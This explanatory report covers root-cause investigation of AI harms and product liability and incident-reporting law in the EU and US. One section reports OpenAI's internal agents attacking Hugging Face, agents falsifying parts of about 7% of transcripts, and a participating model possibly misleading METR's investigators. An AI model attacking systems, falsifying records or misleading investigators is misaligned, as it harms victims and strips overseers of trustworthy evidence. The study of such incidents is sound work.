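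The categories can overlap. For example, a training reward is part of the system, but it also expresses the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to choose whichever category points to a useful repair. That is sensible for prevention, but it means the number of factors in each category doesn't measure that category's share of the blame.

The framework is also weaker on management than the aviation method that partly inspired it, which has separate levels for supervision and for the organisation. The advice on 27 June to let OpenAI's tests continue could count as a contextual factor, but not as a property of the agent or an error in its reasoning. An investigator might overlook it if the form covered only tasks, tools and information.

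### What investigators cannot determine without the model

The victim of an attack can often reconstruct what happened but not why. Hugging Face used its records to trace about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to IST. The records did not show what tasks the agents had received or how OpenAI had trained them. The link to OpenAI became clear only when the two companies compared stolen credentials and other traces.

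*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* illustrates the limits with a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts to recommend a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, instructions and stored documents, so it can check these for tampering and rerun the parts of the system it controls. Only the company that made the model can check whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour.

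METR's position was similar to the firm's. Its researchers read the agents' private reasoning, so they can say something about motives. But they could not run the internal model to test whether it would behave the same way with solvable tasks, a smaller budget or no messages from other agents. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, so the evidence that training had reinforced it comes only from OpenAI.

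A fuller inquiry would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove its causes. METR acknowledges that such an inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral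 body with the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

Even with more access, METR's researchers would have had too much material to read themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack. The researchers found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

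*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models diagnose failures from long logs. The researchers collected 50 failed runs with a median length of 286,000 tokens, and people labelled the first important error in each. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 out of 1. Asking it to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479, but telling it to keep looking for evidence it had not yet examined raised the score to 0.608. Models, like people, tend to settle on the first plausible cause. These logs were shorter than many of METR's.

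Even a perfect score would not solve the problem of interacting causes. Raj and colleagues attribute each failure to one component, such as the model, the software around it, the test environment or the scorer. That works when a failure begins with one error. In the hypothetical case of the new model and the loosened containment, 72 of the 80 extra incidents would have no single correct label.

The missing evidence about July could still come from testing the internal model. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it, and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents the most useful experiment, which would be to run the internal model and an older one on the same tasks in a sealed simulation, with both the July containment and a repaired version. Investigators could then fill in the four cells of the table with real numbers.

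## What counts as a defect and a cause in law

Courts often have to decide what caused a harm without the experiment that would settle it. Legal rules therefore set who has to prove what, and what a judge may assume when proof is unavailable. Whether an update or growth in use explains a rise in harm matters a great deal under some of these rules and hardly at all under others.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

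The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm that their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. Products include software, even if a company supplies it free in the course of its business. People can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost personal data, but not for a bad answer that causes none of these.

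The Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", and the old directive governed only products from before that day, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.

Many chatbots were already on the market by then. Placing on the market means making a product available for the first time, so an old chatbot that only gains users stays under the old rules. An update might bring it under the new ones if it counts as a substantial modification. Unless product-safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one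 or raises the risk. The ten-year limit on claims restarts after such a modification, which suggests that the modified chatbot should count as a new product, although the articles do not state this.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and the effect of any ability to learn or gain new features after launch. A developer therefore can't excuse harmful behaviour merely by showing that the system acquired it later. Courts must also consider when the product left the maker's control, and a maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers may therefore keep control until it shuts the chatbot down.

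Article 11 lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at launch. But this defence is unavailable if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control. So a manufacturer that leaves an old fault unrepaired is in much the same position as one that introduces a new fault.

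Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at launch or while the maker controlled the product. A developer might plead this for a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. But the test is the objective state of knowledge, so the defence probably does not help a company whose own trials were too small. It also becomes hard to sustain against later victims once growth in use has produced several cases. Member states may abolish the defence.

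Under the Directive, releasing a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective, but a court must take account of a recall or other safety intervention. A developer that withdraws an update to see whether the harm stops may therefore create evidence against itself. US federal courts generally do not admit later repairs as proof of a defect, partly to avoid discouraging companies from making them.

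### An invented chatbot in court

Suppose a company launches a health chatbot in the EU in January 2027. People hold 5 million conversations with it in the first five months, and nobody reports an injury. On 1 June the company updates the model, and an advertising campaign doubles use to 2 million conversations a month. By the end of August six users have gone to hospital after taking wrong doses of medicine, and one of them sues.

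The chatbot is software launched after the Directive's starting date, and her injury is of a kind that the Directive covers. She normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Her chat log and hospital record should make the claim plausible, which is enough under Article 9 for a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. She could ask for the numbers of conversations and dosing errors under each version. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence it should, the court presumes that the chatbot is defective.

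Of the 11 million conversations, 6 million came after the update. If the rate of harm had stayed constant, the chance that all six injuries fell in that period would be (6/11)⁶, or 2.6%. Doubled use alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the advertising could also have attracted more people with questions about medicines.

Replaying saved questions through both versions would narrow the possibilities.

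| What the replay shows | Is the chatbot legally defective? | Can the company blame the timing? |
|---|---|---|
| The update introduced the dosing errors | Yes, if users were entitled to expect correct doses | No, because it controls its updates |
| The old version makes the same errors on the new users' questions | Yes, on the same condition | No, because the fault existed at launch |
| Both versions make the same rare errors, and more use produced more of them | Only if users were entitled to expect fewer errors | No, because a steady rate can still be too high |

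The company is liable in both of the first two rows, so the claimant does not need to know which is right, though an engineer does. Growth in use is not a defence, because the safety that one user can expect does not fall when others join.

If she proves the defect, a court presumes under Article 10 that it caused the damage, provided the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, as an overdose is with a dosing error. The company can rebut this presumption, for instance with a log showing that the chatbot gave her the correct dose. It will be harder to show that harms with many other causes, such as suicide, are typical of any defect in a chatbot.

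She may be unable to prove the defect even after disclosure, because the model gives different answers to the same question. A court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if she faces excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly technical ones, and shows that they are likely. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The articles do not define "likely" or "excessive", so judges will have to interpret them. The timing of the six injuries would support her claim, but only weakly without the conversation totals.

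How she describes the defect can matter as much as the evidence. Suppose the old version also caused injuries, and the update raised the rate by a quarter. Four of every five injuries after the update would have happened anyway, so on these figures alone there is a 20% chance that the update caused hers. If she instead argues that the chatbot should always have checked doses against a medical database, and the check would have prevented all five injuries, the same figures no longer weaken her case.

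A third party's contribution to the harm also does not reduce the company's liability, but the claimant's own fault may. The rule on third parties would matter for image tools such as Grok, whose maker blames users for the images they request.

### American tests of a defective design

In the US, liability for defective products is mainly a matter of state law, and courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

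The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, distinguishes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked wheel does. It has a warning defect if it lacks adequate instructions. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California, where the Raine family sued OpenAI, has used both approaches since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under its risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

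Whether the incidents came from an update or from growth in use matters more here than in the EU. If the update caused the dosing errors, the old version is a ready-made alternative design, and the company can hardly argue that it was impractical. If the errors were there from the start, the claimant has to propose another design, such as one with the dose check, and show that it would have worked without making the chatbot much less useful. Refusing every medical question, for example, would prevent dosing errors but also withhold correct advice from many people.

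Increased use can also change the balance of costs and benefits, even if the rate of harm stays the same. Suppose the dose check costs $1 million to build and would prevent one injury per million conversations. At one million conversations, the check costs $1 million per injury prevented. At ten million, it costs $100,000 per injury, so leaving it out is harder to justify. Courts usually judge a design as of the time of sale, which suits a car better than a service that its developer provides anew each day.

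American claimants generally have to show that causation is more likely than not. Some courts have accepted statistical evidence for this if the exposed group's risk is more than twice the normal risk, since the exposure then accounts for more than half of the group's injuries. If an update raised the rate of harm by 25%, no individual claimant could meet that test, even if the update had injured thousands of people.

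### How many failures are significant

Federal vehicle-safety law, by contrast, lets the government require a recall before anyone is hurt, so the government does not have to trace an injury to a defect. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), wheels had broken on GM's pickup trucks, and GM blamed owners for overloading them. A federal appeals court held that a part has a defect if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, which includes foreseeable abuse by owners. Failures from ordinary ageing and wear do not count. The government can prove a defect from the part's failure record alone, without identifying an engineering fault, and the maker can respond by showing that the failures came from abuse it could not have foreseen. For a recall, the defect must also pose an unreasonable risk to safety.

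A significant number only had to be more than trivial. The court named three considerations: the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and the part's importance to safe driving. The first two are rates, so growth in use alone should not change them, though it makes them much easier to measure.

Suppose a type of wheel breaks 4 times in 10 million miles, while comparable wheels break twice over the same distance. If the wheels were equally good, 4 or more failures would still occur about 14% of the time. After use grows tenfold, this type has 40 failures in 100 million miles where 20 would be expected, and the probability of at least that many is below one in 10,000. The failure rate hasn't changed, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the excess. If comparable wheels also broke 40 times, the comparison would show nothing wrong with this type. The government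 would then have to argue that even the normal rate was too high for a part whose failure can kill, and that argument would be equally strong at either volume. It is therefore sensible to read "significant" as setting the same standard after tenfold growth, with the larger count providing stronger evidence.

As a product gains users, its maker has a weaker defence that misuse was unforeseeable. Rare kinds of misuse occur with enough users, and after the first few cases the maker can foresee others like them.

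The count of failures matters less for software when engineers can identify the fault directly, as in Waymo's school-bus recall.

### What companies have to report

Most claims and recalls depend on somebody first noticing a pattern. Article 73 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, these are incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights. Providers must report a death within 10 days, an infrastructure disruption within 2 days and most other serious incidents within 15 days.

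Reporting requires only a weak causal link. A provider has to report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, a suspicion is enough. An injury soon after an update could often meet that standard, which is appropriate for opening an inquiry but far too low for concluding that the update caused the injury.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Act also bars a provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A developer that wants to withdraw a dangerous update at once should therefore notify them immediately and keep a working copy of the withdrawn version. The firm adds that draft Commission guidance gives businesses that use a system 24 hours to tell its provider about a serious incident.

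The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type. Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, so it still applies from 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

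Even then, the Act will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, whether or not it gains customers. Further units of the same model are also exempt, so a provider could sell ten times as many copies of an old system without having to report incidents under Article 73.

General-purpose chatbots are mostly subject to a separate duty. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, calls for a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including users' inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Signatories should also report related patterns from their monitoring, such as near misses. Such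 a report could explain an individual harm well, but the Code does not require it to include the total number of conversations.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, but neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to analyse the results. California's law on frontier AI is narrower still. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident from it. Two require death or bodily injury, one requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth, in which a model deceives its own developer, can count without any harm.

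### Trend reporting for medical devices

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017) requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents, or of expected side effects, if it could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks. They measure the rise against the level they had foreseen, and must set out the statistical method and observation period beforehand in their monitoring plan.

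If a maker foresaw 20 minor incidents per million uses, it would have to file a report if 40 occurred in a month with one million uses, but not if 40 occurred in a month with two million, since that is the rate it predicted. The Regulation also requires makers of all but the lowest-risk devices to record their sales volume, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it.

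Setting the method in advance prevents a company from choosing a flattering one afterwards and limits false alarms. A maker that tests an unchanged device every month at the customary 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With 20,000 expected incidents, a rise of little more than 1% is statistically significant, but the condition about benefits and risks keeps such small changes from automatically requiring a report.

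| Rule | What triggers a report | Information about use |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | One serious incident with a likely causal link | None required |
| General-purpose AI code | One serious incident involving a covered model | None required, though related patterns are |
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | A significant rise in milder incidents | Needed to calculate the frequency |
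| California's rules for testing driverless cars | Each collision | Yearly mileage |

The AI Act does almost the reverse of Article 88. Authorities learn of each serious failure, but not of a steady rise in minor ones that might have been an early sign of it.

### Should incident reports include exposure?

Mengesha and colleagues find that data on deployment and use are missing or unpublished for most AI harms. Companies can choose to release such figures only when they are favourable. A legal duty to report them would end that selection. A simple report could give the number of uses in the latest period and the one before, broken down by software version, with the dates of major changes. Investigators could then check at once whether growth in use was large enough to explain a rise in incidents.

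Exposure data would not show how many harms go unreported, but other industries have measured this. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with US commercial aircraft are reported to the aviation regulator. Perfect reporting would therefore raise the count by only about 10%, so the count could not double without more flights or more collisions per flight. No comparable estimate exists for most AI harms.

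Cost is the most common objection to wider reporting. Sidhu and colleagues warn of the burden on companies and on the authorities that have to read the reports. Developers of hosted services should be able to report total use cheaply, because they already meter it for billing and capacity planning. Sorting conversations by type of use is more expensive, so regulators could wait to ask for it until there has been a series of similar incidents. Developers of models that people download and run themselves often cannot count use at all.

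Companies also regard usage figures as commercially sensitive. A regulator could receive the exact numbers and publish only the change, such as "use grew by a factor of 2.1", which is enough to interpret a trend. Totals reveal little about individual users, but counts for narrow categories might reveal more, so the number of teenagers in a small country who discussed suicide with a particular chatbot should stay confidential.

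The objection about denominators is harder to answer, because a company can choose one that makes its system look safe, such as the number of model outputs in the hospital example. Article 88 partly addresses this by making companies commit to a method before they see the results, and regulators could require two denominators where one is easy to inflate. For deliberate harms such as fraud, there may be no good denominator. To classify the trend in voice-clone fraud, Mengesha and colleagues had to use a broad estimate of the population at risk instead of the number of people criminals had targeted. The incident report template proposed by Sidhu and colleagues lets companies mark the number of people harmed as known, estimated or unknown. It has no field for total use, but one could be added with the same three options.

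Wei and Heim also argue that reporting systems can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold companies to account, but rarely do both, because fear of fines discourages candour. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) gives Article 73 both kinds of purpose. Companies may be more candid about exposure data than about fault, since a steady incident rate can help their case. But a rising rate would hurt it, and under the new Directive an injured person could ask a court to order the company to disclose the underlying figures. Lawmakers could bar the use of the reports as evidence in claims for damages, as US law does with the NTSB's accident reports. They would then have to give victims another way to obtain the figures, which are the evidence a claimant most needs.
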